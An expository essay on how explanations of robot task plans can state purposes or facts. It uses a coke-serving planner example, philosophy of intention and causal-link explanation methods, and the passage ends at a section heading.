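# Attributing intentions to planned actions: when explanations of robot behaviour should speak of purposes and when they should state facts

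## What is a robot's plan, and in what two ways can it be explained?

Many robots decide what to do using a planner, a program that takes a description of the current situation, a description of the desired one and a list of the actions the robot can perform. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the first situation to the second, and the robot performs that sequence. People who live or work alongside such a robot will sometimes want to know why it did something. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) sets out a research programme for software that generates these explanations.

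Such software can word an explanation in two ways. An intentional explanation describes the robot as doing something in order to bring something about. A factual explanation covers only what an action needs, results in and makes possible. The intentional explanation adds a claim about the robot's purpose, which can be false, even though the two kinds of explanation can sound interchangeable.

Robots with explicit planners are still being built. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) work with a home-assistance robot whose task planner turns a person's request into a sequence of skills, such as driving to another room, speaking, or asking someone for help. They acknowledge that in some newer robots a single learned network turns sensor data almost directly into movement, but they argue that modular designs remain essential, partly because a person can inspect what passes between the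 modules, including the plan.

### The coke problem, written out

*Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* (Lindner and Olz, 2022) describes a robot that must serve someone a coke from the fridge and make sure that there is always coke in the fridge. The fridge has room for only one coke, so the robot serves it, which leaves the fridge empty, and then puts a new one in.

The planner represents this world with two variables, cokeInFridge and cokeServed, each either true or false. A *fact* is a variable or its negation, so "there is coke in the fridge" and "there is no coke in the fridge" are both facts, whichever of them is true. A *state* assigns true or false to every variable. In the starting state, there is coke in the fridge and no coke has been served.

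Each action has *preconditions*, facts that must hold before it can run, and *effects*, facts that hold because it ran.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| ServeCoke | coke in the fridge | coke served; no coke in the fridge |
| RefillFridge | no coke in the fridge | coke in the fridge |

The precondition of RefillFridge is unusual. Lindner and Olz require the fridge to contain no coke because a second one would not fit. The awkward explanations that make the example interesting depend on this precondition, which would be unnecessary if the fridge were larger. ServeCoke does not require the coke to be unserved, so the model allows the robot to serve coke again.

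The *goal* is also a set of facts: coke served, coke in the fridge. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which all goal facts hold. In Lindner and Olz's notation, an action A is applicable in a state s if pre(A) ⊆ s, meaning that s contains all of A's preconditions. Applying A replaces every fact in s that eff(A) contradicts and leaves the others unchanged. Each action in a plan must be applicable when its turn comes.

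The plan for the coke robot is ServeCoke, then RefillFridge.

| | Coke in the fridge | Coke served |
|---|---|---|
| Start | true | false |
| After ServeCoke | false | true |
| After RefillFridge | true | true |
| Goal | true | true |

ServeCoke can run at the start because there is coke in the fridge. It flips both variables, so someone now has a drink and the fridge is empty. RefillFridge can run only once the fridge is empty, and it flips the fridge variable back. Each state along the way permits exactly one of the two actions, so the planner never has to choose between them. Both actions are necessary, because ServeCoke provides the drink and empties the fridge so that it can be refilled, and RefillFridge restocks it.

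The formal goal does not quite match the request. The person asked for coke to *always* be in the fridge, but the goal covers only the final state, and the fridge is empty for a while before then. A planner that had to keep coke in the fridge at every moment would find no plan, because serving the only coke empties the fridge. Someone who asks why the fridge was empty for two minutes is therefore asking about something the formal goal allowed.

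Lindner and Olz also ran a problem of this kind on a real robot, PAL Robotics' TIAGo. The robot starts in an office with the door to the lab closed, and its goal is to be in the lab with the office protected from noise. It can ask a human to open the door, move through the doorway, and ask a human to close the door. Fast Downward, a standard planner, returned these three actions in that order. However, the paper lists only "in the office" as a precondition of the move, which would let the robot reach the goal by moving alone. The three-step plan makes sense only if the door must also be open. The omission is presumably a slip in the printed version, since the planner did return three steps, but software that worked from the printed list could not report that opening the door makes the move possible.

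Planners usually receive such descriptions in a standard format, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of how robots can explain themselves, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) treat the preconditions and effects in a PDDL file as a causal model. That is a fair description of what an explanation program has to work with: the starting facts, the goal facts, and what each action requires and changes. The plan adds only the order of the actions, and no entry marks an effect as wanted or unwanted.

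### One step, two explanations

Suppose someone sees the robot put a coke in the fridge and asks about it. An intentional explanation would be:

> The robot refilled the fridge in order to have coke in it again.

A factual explanation of the same step would be:

> There being no coke in the fridge enables refilling it. Refilling the fridge results in there being coke in the fridge.

Anyone can check the factual version against the table of actions, which lists both the precondition and the effect. That version would be just as true if nobody had wanted coke in the fridge. The intentional version includes the same effect and adds that the robot acted in order to achieve it. This looks right here, since coke in the fridge is one of the two goal facts. But explaining the other action in the same way gives "the robot served the coke in order to empty the fridge", which no one would accept.

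Software can produce such a sentence if it treats an effect as intended whenever that effect plays a causal role in the plan. This is the informal definition in *DPOCL*, a paper about programs that plan texts. The empty fridge plays a causal role because RefillFridge cannot run unless the fridge is empty.

The connecting words in an explanation affect what the speaker is claiming. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, which explains how to mark the relations between clauses in Wall Street Journal articles, has separate labels for purpose and result. A purpose is why someone undertook an action, and a result is what came of it. If "in order" fits between the clauses, the relation is usually purpose, and if "therefore" fits better, it is result. For example, when a share price rises to close at a new figure, the close is a result, because the price did not rise in order to close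 there.

"So that" is a less dependable sign of purpose than it looks, because it can also introduce a result. The previous edition of the treebank had no label for purpose, and its annotators marked every "so that" as a result. When the annotators reviewed the 31 cases, they changed 21 to purpose and left 10 as results. "The robot served the coke so that the fridge was empty" reports a result, while "so that it could refill the fridge" sounds like a motive. A plain "to" is also ambiguous. Next to words such as "need" or "require", it tends to state a condition. For example, "the robot needs coke in the fridge to serve one" means that coke must be there *if* the robot is to serve one, without indicating what the robot intends.

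| Wording | What the speaker claims | Where to check it for the coke robot |
|---|---|---|
| "in order to" | a purpose | no single entry in the model |
| "so that" | a purpose, or sometimes only a result | depends on the reading |
| "results in" | an effect | the effects of the action |
| "enables" | an effect that a later action needs | the effects of one action, the preconditions of another |
| "requires" | a need | preconditions, or the goal |
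| "fulfills the goal" | a match with a goal fact | the list of goal facts |

The last four rows follow the wording that Lindner and Olz chose for their own robot. Two of the words need care. "Requires" can state a precondition, as in "serving a coke requires coke in the fridge". But an empty fridge requires refilling only because the goal cannot be reached without coke in it, so this use implies the goal without naming it. "Achieves" is also doubtful. Lindner and Olz present one version of the coke explanation as free of words that signal achievement or purpose, yet its last sentence says that refilling the fridge *achieves* there being coke in it. Their later scheme uses "results in" there, which is safer.

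The two linguistic sources differ on whether a purpose needs someone to have it. According to the treebank manual, purpose generally makes sense only for actions with a volitional agent, one that acts by its own will. Yet one of the manual's own examples of purpose is a sentence about car suspension systems that sense the road and adjust the ride. The RST site's *Relation Definitions* is a reference list for Rhetorical Structure Theory, another scheme for describing how the parts of a text relate to each other. Its purpose relation covers both volitional and non-volitional cases. English speakers often talk about the purposes of machines, but this doesn't establish whether machines have purposes.

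### What hangs on the choice

A false statement about a robot's purpose misleads people who act on it. Someone who believes that the robot served the coke in order to empty the fridge will expect it to empty the fridge on other occasions, even when no guest wants a drink. An engineer who believes this will look for a mistake in the robot's goal. Stating only that serving the coke results in an empty fridge does not encourage either error.

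A statement of bare facts can be accurate and still not answer the question. Fox and colleagues count "Why did you do that?" among the most fundamental questions about a plan, and they warn against answers that state the obvious. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is true of nearly every step in a sensible plan, so it gives the questioner no new information. In their view, people who ask for an explanation want knowledge that they think the system has and they lack. Their example is a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It does this because the network must supply power without overheating during the evening peak, when the load is too heavy to reconfigure anything. An accurate list of the reversal's immediate effects would not explain to an operator why the planner chose it.

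Fox and colleagues suggest that, for a long plan, the answer can be as simple as saying that action A is in the plan to allow action B. The word "to" already expresses a purpose, though a modest one, for A's place in the plan. A factual explanation using "enables" comes close to this, and would probably be enough for the transformer but not for the coke robot. If someone asks why the robot served the coke, "this results in there being no coke in the fridge, which enables refilling it" is a true but bad answer, because a listener who has asked *why* will hear a purpose in it.

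When a plan is short, "why did you do A?" often means "I would have done B", according to Fox and colleagues. If someone asks why the robot did not refill the fridge before serving, the explanation need not mention purposes. It can simply state that the fridge was full, so the precondition of RefillFridge did not hold.

Whether an explanation is useful also depends on who receives it. Marfil and colleagues point out that an explanation drawn from the planner's internal model is valid only for someone who knows that model intimately, and most people in a home do not. Love and colleagues similarly observe that users rarely know how a robot works inside, so they ask why it did not go to the kitchen rather than why its pose estimation failed. When Love and colleagues scored explanations, they accepted one as accurate only if it named the root cause and contained nothing false.

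One question about a sentence such as "the robot refilled the fridge in order to have coke in it again" is whether it can be true. The planner compared sets of facts until it found a sequence of actions that fitted. Whether a robot that follows such a sequence acts for a purpose depends on what having a purpose requires, and theories of intention disagree about that.

Even if an explanation that states a purpose can be true, the program that writes it must still establish that it is true of this step and this effect, and the lists of preconditions and effects may not be enough. Some current systems do not attempt this check. In Love and colleagues' robot, a large language model explains the plan. It composes an answer from the text of the person's instruction, the plan, any errors in turning the plan into skills, the status of each skill, and the question.

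Lindner and Olz concede that purely factual wording might not foster the impression of a "competently intentional agent". They did not test this, and they leave the choice of wording to later empirical work. But wording that states a purpose could lead listeners to expect too much of the robot. A person who hears that the robot refilled the fridge *in order to* have coke there may assume that it will check whether the coke is cold by the time the next guest arrives, and the model has no variable for that.

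## Can a planning program do something in order to achieve a goal?

"The thermostat turned on the heating in order to keep the room warm" is ordinary English, and few people who say it think the thermostat had anything in mind. "Anna turned on the heating in order to keep the room warm" has the same grammar and claims much more. Whether the coke robot refilled the fridge in order to have coke in it depends on which claim the sentence makes. There are at least four candidates, listed here from weakest to strongest:

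- *Function*: the action does a job that someone designed the system to do.
- *Selection*: the system contains a representation of a goal, and it performs the action because a search or calculation found that the action leads there.
- *Commitment*: the system has also settled on a plan. It keeps to the plan, checks whether the plan is working, and drops it only for a reason.
- *Conscious purpose*: the system is aware of what it is doing and means to do it.

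In people, selection, commitment and conscious purpose usually occur together, so we rarely need to separate them in everyday speech. A machine can have some of them without the others. The coke robot's planner satisfies the selection meaning, but commitment requires machinery that a planner alone doesn't have.

### What a purpose is in people

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In that sense, as O'Brien quotes her in *Actions and questions*, a positive answer "gives a reason for acting". A man who says he stumbled because the carpet was loose has explained the stumble, but he hasn't given a reason for stumbling.

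Anscombe's best-known example is a man moving his arm up and down. If we ask why, the answer is that he is pumping water. If we ask why he is pumping, the answer is that he is replenishing the water supply of a house, and he is doing that because he means to poison the people inside. Most of these answers redescribe the same arm movement in terms of something further that it brings about, so the man isn't doing several things one after another.

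An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the case of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally, with a single blow. Similarly, one movement of the coke robot's arm both serves the coke and empties the fridge. If the robot does anything intentionally, it could be serving the coke intentionally without intentionally emptying the fridge.

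Anscombe also holds that someone who does P in order that Q must treat "But if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. Suppose a neighbour tells the man that the pipe is broken and the water will never reach the house. If the man accepts this, he may go on pumping for the exercise, but he can't still claim to be pumping in order to fill the tank. This condition is a convenient test for machines, since we can check what happens to the action when its connection to the result disappears.

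Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) adds the requirement that the reason someone acts on cause the action. Such a reason consists of a belief and what Davidson called a pro-attitude, which is a desire or other favourable attitude. Suppose a man walks to the kitchen when he is hungry and also wants to avoid a phone call. Either reason would justify the trip, but he may have gone only because of the call. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson thought that only causation could account for the difference between a reason that would justify an action and the reason someone acted on. If the man went because of the call, his desire to avoid it and his belief that leaving the room would do so caused him to go.

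Davidson's view that reasons are causes was unpopular at the time. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, many of his contemporaries thought reasons could not be causes of anything, so "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose" did not explain his kneeling by citing a cause. Anscombe also rejected the causal view. Davidson largely won the argument, but his account has a well-known gap, the problem of deviant causal chains, which Speaks (2004) discusses in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. In Davidson's later example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go in order to be rid of the man. The belief and desire have to cause the movement in the right way,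 and there is no generally accepted account of what that way is.

Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s concentrated on what is special about having a plan, which neither Anscombe's question nor Davidson's pair of attitudes captures. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises his view that desires describe states an agent may prefer, while intentions are commitments to courses of action and constrain later deliberation. In his theory, an intention gives the agent problems to solve, rules out conflicting options, and leads the agent to check whether its efforts are succeeding. For example, a host who intends to serve a guest a coke at eight has to work out where to get the coke, won't promise the last can to a neighbour, and checks at eight whether the guest has a drink. If she only wanted the guest to have a coke, she might do none of this.

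Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put Bratman's account of intention into logic in their 1990 paper "Intention Is Choice with Commitment". Their definition centres on the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal when it believes that a statement is now false, has the goal that it be true later, and will not drop that goal until it believes that the statement has become true or never will. A fuller version also lets the agent drop a goal when the reason for it has gone. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that later formalisms are easier to use but have mostly kept the same idea, and calls intention a contested term in artificial intelligence.

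### Does any of this apply to a machine?

The permissive answer comes mainly from Daniel Dennett, who said we can predict what a thing will do by using physics, by assuming it will work as designed, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a method he called the intentional stance. On his account, there is no further question about whether a system "really" has beliefs. Anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*).

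Many people find this too permissive, because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. List is more cautious. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. An explanation could therefore be useful and still be wrong about the system it describes.

John McCarthy defended the permissive view on practical grounds. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief or an intention to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Someone with a program's complete listing could in principle work out everything it does without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy argues that ascribing beliefs would still help,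 because one usually can't observe the program's exact state, a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and the designer probably thought in terms of information and goals.

McCarthy's example is a thermostat, chosen partly as a provocation. It switches the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He doesn't ascribe to it beliefs about other things, such as who won the battle of Waterloo. He admits that this adds little to our understanding of thermostats. He prefers the most economical ascription that accounts for the behaviour, so he ascribes no beliefs to stones.

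John Searle took that thermostat as proof that something had gone wrong. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The man hands out good answers to questions he doesn't understand. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, or for having mental states about anything, because the symbols have meaning only for the people who write the program and read its output. He argues that connecting the room to a camera and a robot arm wouldn't help, since the man would just receive more symbols. On this view, the coke robot's *cokeInFridge* is about coke only because a programmer decided that it was. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Velasquez made a similar distinction for corporations, on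 which individual people literally have intentions because each has a conscious mind, while groups have them only "as if".

McCarthy had already conceded part of this. He writes that there is no need to say the thermostat understands the concept of "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. But he still counts a state as a belief if it functions enough like one, even when its meaning comes from us, and Searle doesn't. It is hard to see what experiment on a thermostat would settle this disagreement.

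In 1976, Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers give to parts of their programs. Programmers who use such names assume what they ought to show. McDermott suggested calling the part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it does some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), who quotes the warning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, adds that such shorthand can mislead experts as well as the public.

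If we rename the planner's goal list G0034, its variables P1 and P2, and its actions A1 and A2, it still searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a state matching G0034. If we then change the contents of G0034, it produces a different sequence. So even without the English labels, we can say that the planner's output depends on a stored description of an end state and on a model of what each action does. The selection meaning requires only this. Renaming leaves open Searle's questions of whether G0034 is *wanted* and whether P1 is about coke.

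Another objection concerns where the goal comes from. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, a possible alternative outcome and a moment of conscious decision, whereas people outside an AI system set its "intentions" for it. Calling the system an agent then draws attention away from the companies and authorities that use it for their own purposes. This objection has force as a point about responsibility, but it proves less about whether a system can act "in order to" achieve a goal. A shop assistant whose manager tells him to keep the fridge stocked still refills it in order to have coke there, although the goal was the manager's. One could reply that the assistant took the goal on and could have refused, while a planner can't refuse anything. That difference is real, but it matters for commitment or conscious purpose. Selection only requires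 that the goal be represented and that it guide the choice of actions.

The same paper points out that AI systems behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers build in. List answers that a true low-level description doesn't make a high-level one false. For example, a computer running a spreadsheet can also be described as electricity moving through chips. People can also be described at a low level without mentioning purposes.

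Some theorists set conditions for agency that no planning program could meet. On the enactivist view, which Fourie summarises, an agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings, regulate its interactions with them, and have norms that come from what it needs to exist. An animal dies if it finds no food, but nothing comparable happens to the coke robot when the fridge stays empty, so on this view the robot has no purposes of its own, however well it plans.

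Large language models have reopened the argument. Murray Shanahan's "Talking About Large Language Models" (2024) accepts words such as "believes" and "knows" as convenient shorthand. But he warns that a bare language model continues text with likely words, which people easily forget because the text is so fluent. In his view, belief in the full sense needs some way of checking against the world. By contrast, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that many philosophical accounts of belief and desire allow language agents, which combine a language model with other components, to have both. One exception it mentions is psychofunctionalism, which ties beliefs to how human minds work internally. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who think that whether a language model has beliefs is largely an empirical question, since an accurate internal map might help it predict text.

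In a robot like the one Love and colleagues built, a planner selects the actions and a language model explains them. Shanahan's caution applies more to the explanation than to the action. The planner may well have selected the refill because of the goal, but the language model didn't select it, and may have written "in order to" because explanations usually contain that phrase.

### A thermostat, a planner and a BDI agent

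The four meanings are easier to tell apart when one changes something and watches what the machine does.

A thermostat is designed to keep rooms warm, so "it turned on the heating in order to keep the room warm" is true in the function meaning. McCarthy would add that it has a goal, and it does contain a set temperature. But the thermostat has no model of what heating does. If someone rewired the system so that the switch started an air conditioner, the thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room, making the room colder. Selection requires finding that one action leads to warmth and another doesn't, and nothing in the thermostat corresponds to that.

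The kind of classical planner that produced the plan ServeCoke, RefillFridge does have such a model. List gives two conditions for a mental state to be what makes the difference to an action. The agent would not perform the action without the state, and with it would also perform the action in other similar circumstances. Here the goal list can stand in for the mental state. If "coke in the fridge" is deleted from the list, the planner returns ServeCoke alone. If "coke served" is deleted instead, the plan is empty, because the remaining goal already holds at the start. Restoring either entry brings back the corresponding action, as it would in any similar kitchen.

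Anscombe's condition leads to the same conclusion. If someone edits the action table so that RefillFridge no longer results in coke in the fridge, the planner stops proposing that action. In this limited sense, refilling for the sake of coke is incompatible with "if you refill, there still won't be coke".

It is less clear whether the planner meets Davidson's requirement. The goal list and the table of effects both play a causal role, through an orderly search rather than anything like the climber's nervousness, but whether they amount to a desire and a belief is still disputed. *Active Inference* (2026), restating Davidson for AI systems, also includes options that the agent can weigh, and List thinks every intentional explanation assumes that the agent had alternatives. The coke problem allows only one action in each state, so the planner can only weigh acting against stopping. Most planning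 problems offer more options. It would be odd to say that the robot acts for a goal in a kitchen with two fridges but not in a kitchen with one, so it is probably reasonable to treat the coke robot as acting for a goal too.

All of this applies only while the planner is running, and it stops once it has printed a plan. Suppose the robot serves the coke and a flatmate then puts a new one in the fridge. The goal is now complete, but a simple controller that works through the list of steps will still come to RefillFridge, whose precondition is false because the fridge is full. The robot may report an error or try to push a second can into a space for one. Similarly, if the guest leaves before the robot reaches the fridge, the robot will still take the coke to the guest's empty chair. This is not what Bratman means by commitment, because no part of the system checks whether the plan still makes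 sense.

Engineers often deal with this by running the planner again whenever the world differs from what the plan predicted. The robot then notices the flatmate's can and stops. Replanning gives the robot a goal that persists, but its plan may not persist, because each run starts from nothing and could return a quite different plan. Earlier decisions therefore don't rule out any later options.

BDI agents try to supply what is missing. The letters stand for belief, desire and intention, and the programs keep a separate store for each: what they take to be the case, what they are to achieve, and which plans they have adopted. Inclezan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An ASP Methodology for Understanding Narratives about Stereotypical Activities*, describe a close relative by Blount, Gelfond and Balduccini. Its unit is an *activity*, a plan stored together with the goal it is meant to achieve.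 The program observes the world, tries to explain anything unexpected, and then works out its intended action, which can be:

- to continue an activity that it still expects to succeed;
- to stop one whose goal has been reached or abandoned;
- to stop one that it no longer expects to succeed;
- to start a new one.

If nothing will achieve the goal, or there is no goal, it waits.

Inclezan and colleagues used this to answer questions about restaurant stories. In one, a waitress tells Nicole that her soup is on the house, and the program should conclude that Nicole didn't pay. In another, lentil soup isn't on the menu, and the program should conclude that Nicole gave up her plan to eat it. With the same machinery, the coke robot would stop in the case of the flatmate's can because its goal already holds. If the flatmate instead locks the fridge, the robot would stop because its plan can't succeed,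 and it would look for another.

This fits Cohen and Levesque's definition closely. McDermott would still ask whether the store labelled "intentions" in a given program deserves that label. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) describes a "semantic gap" between theories of intention and the programming languages based on them. In a BDI program that never checks its plans against each other, "intentions" is only a variable name, but a program that does check them has something that plays much of the role Bratman described.

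| System | Function | Selection | Commitment | Conscious purpose | What a listener may infer from "in order to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | no | no | no evidence | The heating will come on whenever the reading is low, even with the window open |
| Classical planner, one plan | yes | yes, while it computes | no | no evidence | A different goal, or different known effects, could have produced a different plan |
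| BDI agent | yes | yes | yes, if its program really monitors and revises | no evidence | The robot will also stop or change course if the goal is already met or the plan can't work |

The last column matters most to someone living with the robot. A person told that a BDI agent went to the fridge in order to restock it may reasonably go out and leave the restocking to the robot. The same explanation gives no such assurance about a robot that only follows a finished plan. The entry under conscious purpose is "No evidence" because nothing in the way these systems work requires awareness, and they would behave the same without it.

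### An agent can have false things said about it

Deciding whether a system is an agent doesn't settle what it did or why. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Even if we accept his way of speaking about thermostats, both explanations were false. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Which explanation was correct also determined what the plumber had to replace.

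He makes the same point with two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One blames the knees and the other blames the weight on the downhill ski. A film of the fall settles the disagreement because the instructors share a theory of skiing. For the coke robot, the shared theory consists of the action table and the goal, and the disputed sentence is "the robot served the coke in order to empty the fridge".

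Even if we grant that the robot is fully an agent, it does not meet Anscombe's condition for serving the coke in order to empty the fridge. Suppose a new can drops into place whenever someone takes one, so that serving the coke doesn't leave the fridge empty. The planner still returns ServeCoke, and returns only that, since both goals now hold after one step. The condition fails because "If you serve it, the fridge won't be empty" makes no difference to the serving. By contrast, if ServeCoke no longer got the drink to the guest, the planner would no longer return it.

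Some planners arguably do have an empty fridge as a goal of sorts. A planner that searches backwards starts from the goal and looks for actions that could have produced it. RefillFridge could have put the coke in the fridge, and it requires an empty fridge, so the planner adds "no coke in the fridge" to its list of conditions to bring about. A planner that searches forwards from the starting state never adds that condition, yet it returns the same plan. Even in the backward search, the list also includes "coke served", which is enough by itself to require ServeCoke, so the robot would serve the coke even if RefillFridge did not need an empty fridge.

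General rules for describing planners in mental terms can get this wrong. List quotes a suggestion by Tim Miller, who studies explanation in AI, that in classical planning, goals represent desires, the model of the environment represents beliefs, and intermediate or landmark states represent intentions. A landmark is something that must be true at some point in every plan that works. In the coke problem, the empty fridge is a landmark because no plan can serve the only coke without emptying the fridge. Read literally, Miller's mapping implies that the robot intended the fridge to be empty. The mapping is a reasonable guide to which parts of a planner resemble which parts of a mind, but it doesn't establish that a particular statement about the robot's intentions is true.

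Formal theories of intention can stumble at the same place. Souza and colleagues first define what it is admissible to intend. Leaving out their provision for context, the definition is

AdmInt(ψ) ≡ G(ψ) ∧ E(ψ) ∧ ¬B(ψ)

Here G(ψ) means that ψ holds in all the most desirable states of the world, E(ψ) that it holds in some possible state, and B(ψ) that the agent believes it already holds. To intend ψ outright, the agent must also have adopted a plan that brings ψ about and that it believes it can carry out. They then prove that an agent that intends to carry out a plan intends the plan's post-condition, everything the plan lists as its result.

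For ServeCoke, that result is "coke served and no coke in the fridge". The robot's most desirable states all have coke in the fridge, so this isn't an admissible intention, and the robot can't intend to serve the coke as a separate step. If we changed its desires to make this result admissible, the robot would also intend the empty fridge. Treating ServeCoke and RefillFridge as a single plan, whose result is a served coke and a full fridge, solves this problem. But then the theory doesn't explain why the robot took the first step, which is what the person in the kitchen asked. Philosophers faced the problem of separating the intended effects of a step from its side effects long before planning programs existed.

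## How does software turn a plan into purpose statements, and where do they go wrong?

Programs that explain plans usually work without a theory of intention. Most of them rely on the *causal link*, a record that one action produces a fact which a later action or the goal needs, and that nothing undoes the fact in between. Planners of the early 1990s built plans by adding actions in no fixed order, and used these links to record their commitments. As Farrell and Ware explain in *Causal Link Semantics for Narrative Planning Using Numeric Fluents* (2017), once the planner had used an effect of one step to satisfy a precondition of another, it could not place a step between them that undid the effect. Explanation programs reuse the links because a list of which action supports which looks very much like a list of reasons.

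### Finding the links in a finished plan

Suppose action A comes before action B in a plan. Then (A, e, B) is a causal link if

- e ∈ eff(A), so A produces the fact e;
- e ∈ pre(B), so B needs it;
- no action between A and B has ¬e among its effects.

A is the producer and B is the consumer. A link can also begin at the starting state if e was true from the start, which is written (Init, e, B). It can end at the goal if e is a goal fact, which is written (A, e, Goal).

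Planners that search forward from the starting state, such as Fast Downward, usually return a plan without any links, so the explanation program has to work them out afterwards. Lindner and Olz give the usual procedure:

1. List every open need, meaning each goal fact and each precondition of each action.
2. For each need, start at the point where the plan needs the fact and walk back one action at a time.
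3. Stop at the nearest action that has the fact among its effects, and record a link from it.
4. If no earlier action produces the fact, it was true at the start, so record a link from Init.

The procedure doesn't have to check whether an action undid the fact after its nearest producer. If one had, the fact would be false when the plan needed it, and the plan wouldn't work.

The coke robot's plan has two goal facts and two preconditions to account for, so the procedure finds four links.

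| Open need | Walking back | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: coke served | RefillFridge doesn't produce it; ServeCoke does | (ServeCoke, cokeServed, Goal) |
| Goal: coke in the fridge | RefillFridge produces it | (RefillFridge, cokeInFridge, Goal) |
| RefillFridge: no coke in the fridge | ServeCoke produces it | (ServeCoke, ¬cokeInFridge, RefillFridge) |
| ServeCoke: coke in the fridge | no earlier action | (Init, cokeInFridge, ServeCoke) |

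Links are good at showing what a plan depends on. Bercher, Höller and colleagues, who build planners for assistance systems, call a link active when its producer has run and its consumer hasn't. Their system starts a plan repair if the fact on an active link changes. If a flatmate restocks the fridge before the robot does, the fact on the active link from ServeCoke to RefillFridge, that the fridge is empty, becomes false, so the system would look for a new plan. Monitoring the empty fridge makes sense because the next action depends on it, even though nobody wanted the fridge to be empty.

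### From a link to "in order to"

Lindner and Olz call the common way of putting links into words the standard approach. It turns (A, e, B) into a sentence of this form:

> The robot does A in order to achieve e, which enables B.

This often works. Fox and colleagues give the example of getting a key to open a door later. The link from getting the key to opening the door is labelled with the fact of having the key, which a person would give as the purpose.

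The method can also produce a purpose statement for every action, provided the plan contains no superfluous actions. Every action then has at least one outgoing link, because a planner could drop an action whose effects nothing needed. But an action can have more than one outgoing link, and ServeCoke has two. The template turns one into "the robot served the coke in order to have coke served" and the other into "the robot served the coke in order to have no coke in the fridge, which enables refilling it".

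Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, gave explanations from links a logical form. Their program writes CR(s, p, s′) for a causal link and Nec(s) for the claim that the plan needs step s. A step is necessary if it establishes a goal fact, or if it establishes a precondition of another necessary step:

CR(s, p, s′) ∧ Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s)

An explanation of a step is a proof that the step is necessary. Further rules cover steps that the planner introduced by breaking a larger task into smaller ones. In one example, someone wants to send a photo from a phone. Opening the album is necessary to select a picture, selecting a picture is necessary for the e-mail step, and the e-mail step is part of the task that the user set.

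For the coke robot, these rules give two proofs that ServeCoke is necessary. ServeCoke establishes "coke served", a goal fact. It also establishes that the fridge is empty, which RefillFridge needs to establish the other goal fact. Both proofs are correct, since "necessary" only means that the plan would stop working without the step.

Neither proof includes a purpose. Seegebarth and colleagues call the proof a raw explanation and leave other software to put it into words. But Bercher and colleagues present the same technique as help for a user who is "confused about the actual purpose" of an action. This overstates what the proof shows, because proving that the plan needs a step doesn't establish what the step is for.

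Seegebarth and colleagues had already noticed that a sound explanation can be strange. Their program could prove that the user had to send the picture because one goal was to have it attached to an e-mail, although people attach a picture in order to send it. They let whoever describes the domain define a broader goal, having the picture transferred, that covers both the attachment and the e-mail. This doesn't help the coke robot, since nobody would want a broader goal that includes an empty fridge.

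They also found that there can be thousands of proofs to choose from. They tested a plan with 26 elementary steps and 21 larger tasks, and gave the program two seconds for each of the 47. It found between 1 and 8,147 explanations for each, averaging 961, and was still searching when time ran out on ten of the 47. Steps near the beginning of a plan tend to have the most explanations, because there are more routes from them to the goal. The program had no measure of which explanation was best.

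In January 2020, teams at the German Aerospace Center competed to give their robots a green button that makes them say what they are doing when pressed once, and why when pressed again. Stulp, Bauer and colleagues describe the winner, a humanoid called Rollin' Justin, in *Explainability and Knowledge Representation in Robotics*. If someone asks why it is rotating a solar panel, it replies that it is trying to get the panel aligned for cleaning, then wipe it, and finally have it clean. On the next press it says, "I don't know. Nobody told me."

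When an action has several outgoing links, Justin follows the one for the effect listed first in the action's description. Stulp and colleagues typically consider this the desired main effect and the others side effects. With this rule, the coke robot would give the right answer as long as someone had typed "coke served" before "no coke in the fridge". But the order makes no difference to the planner, so if the next engineer reversed it, the robot would behave exactly as before and explain that it served the coke in order to empty the fridge. The engineer may not know that the order determines which effect the robot gives as its purpose.

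### PlanVerb and its survey

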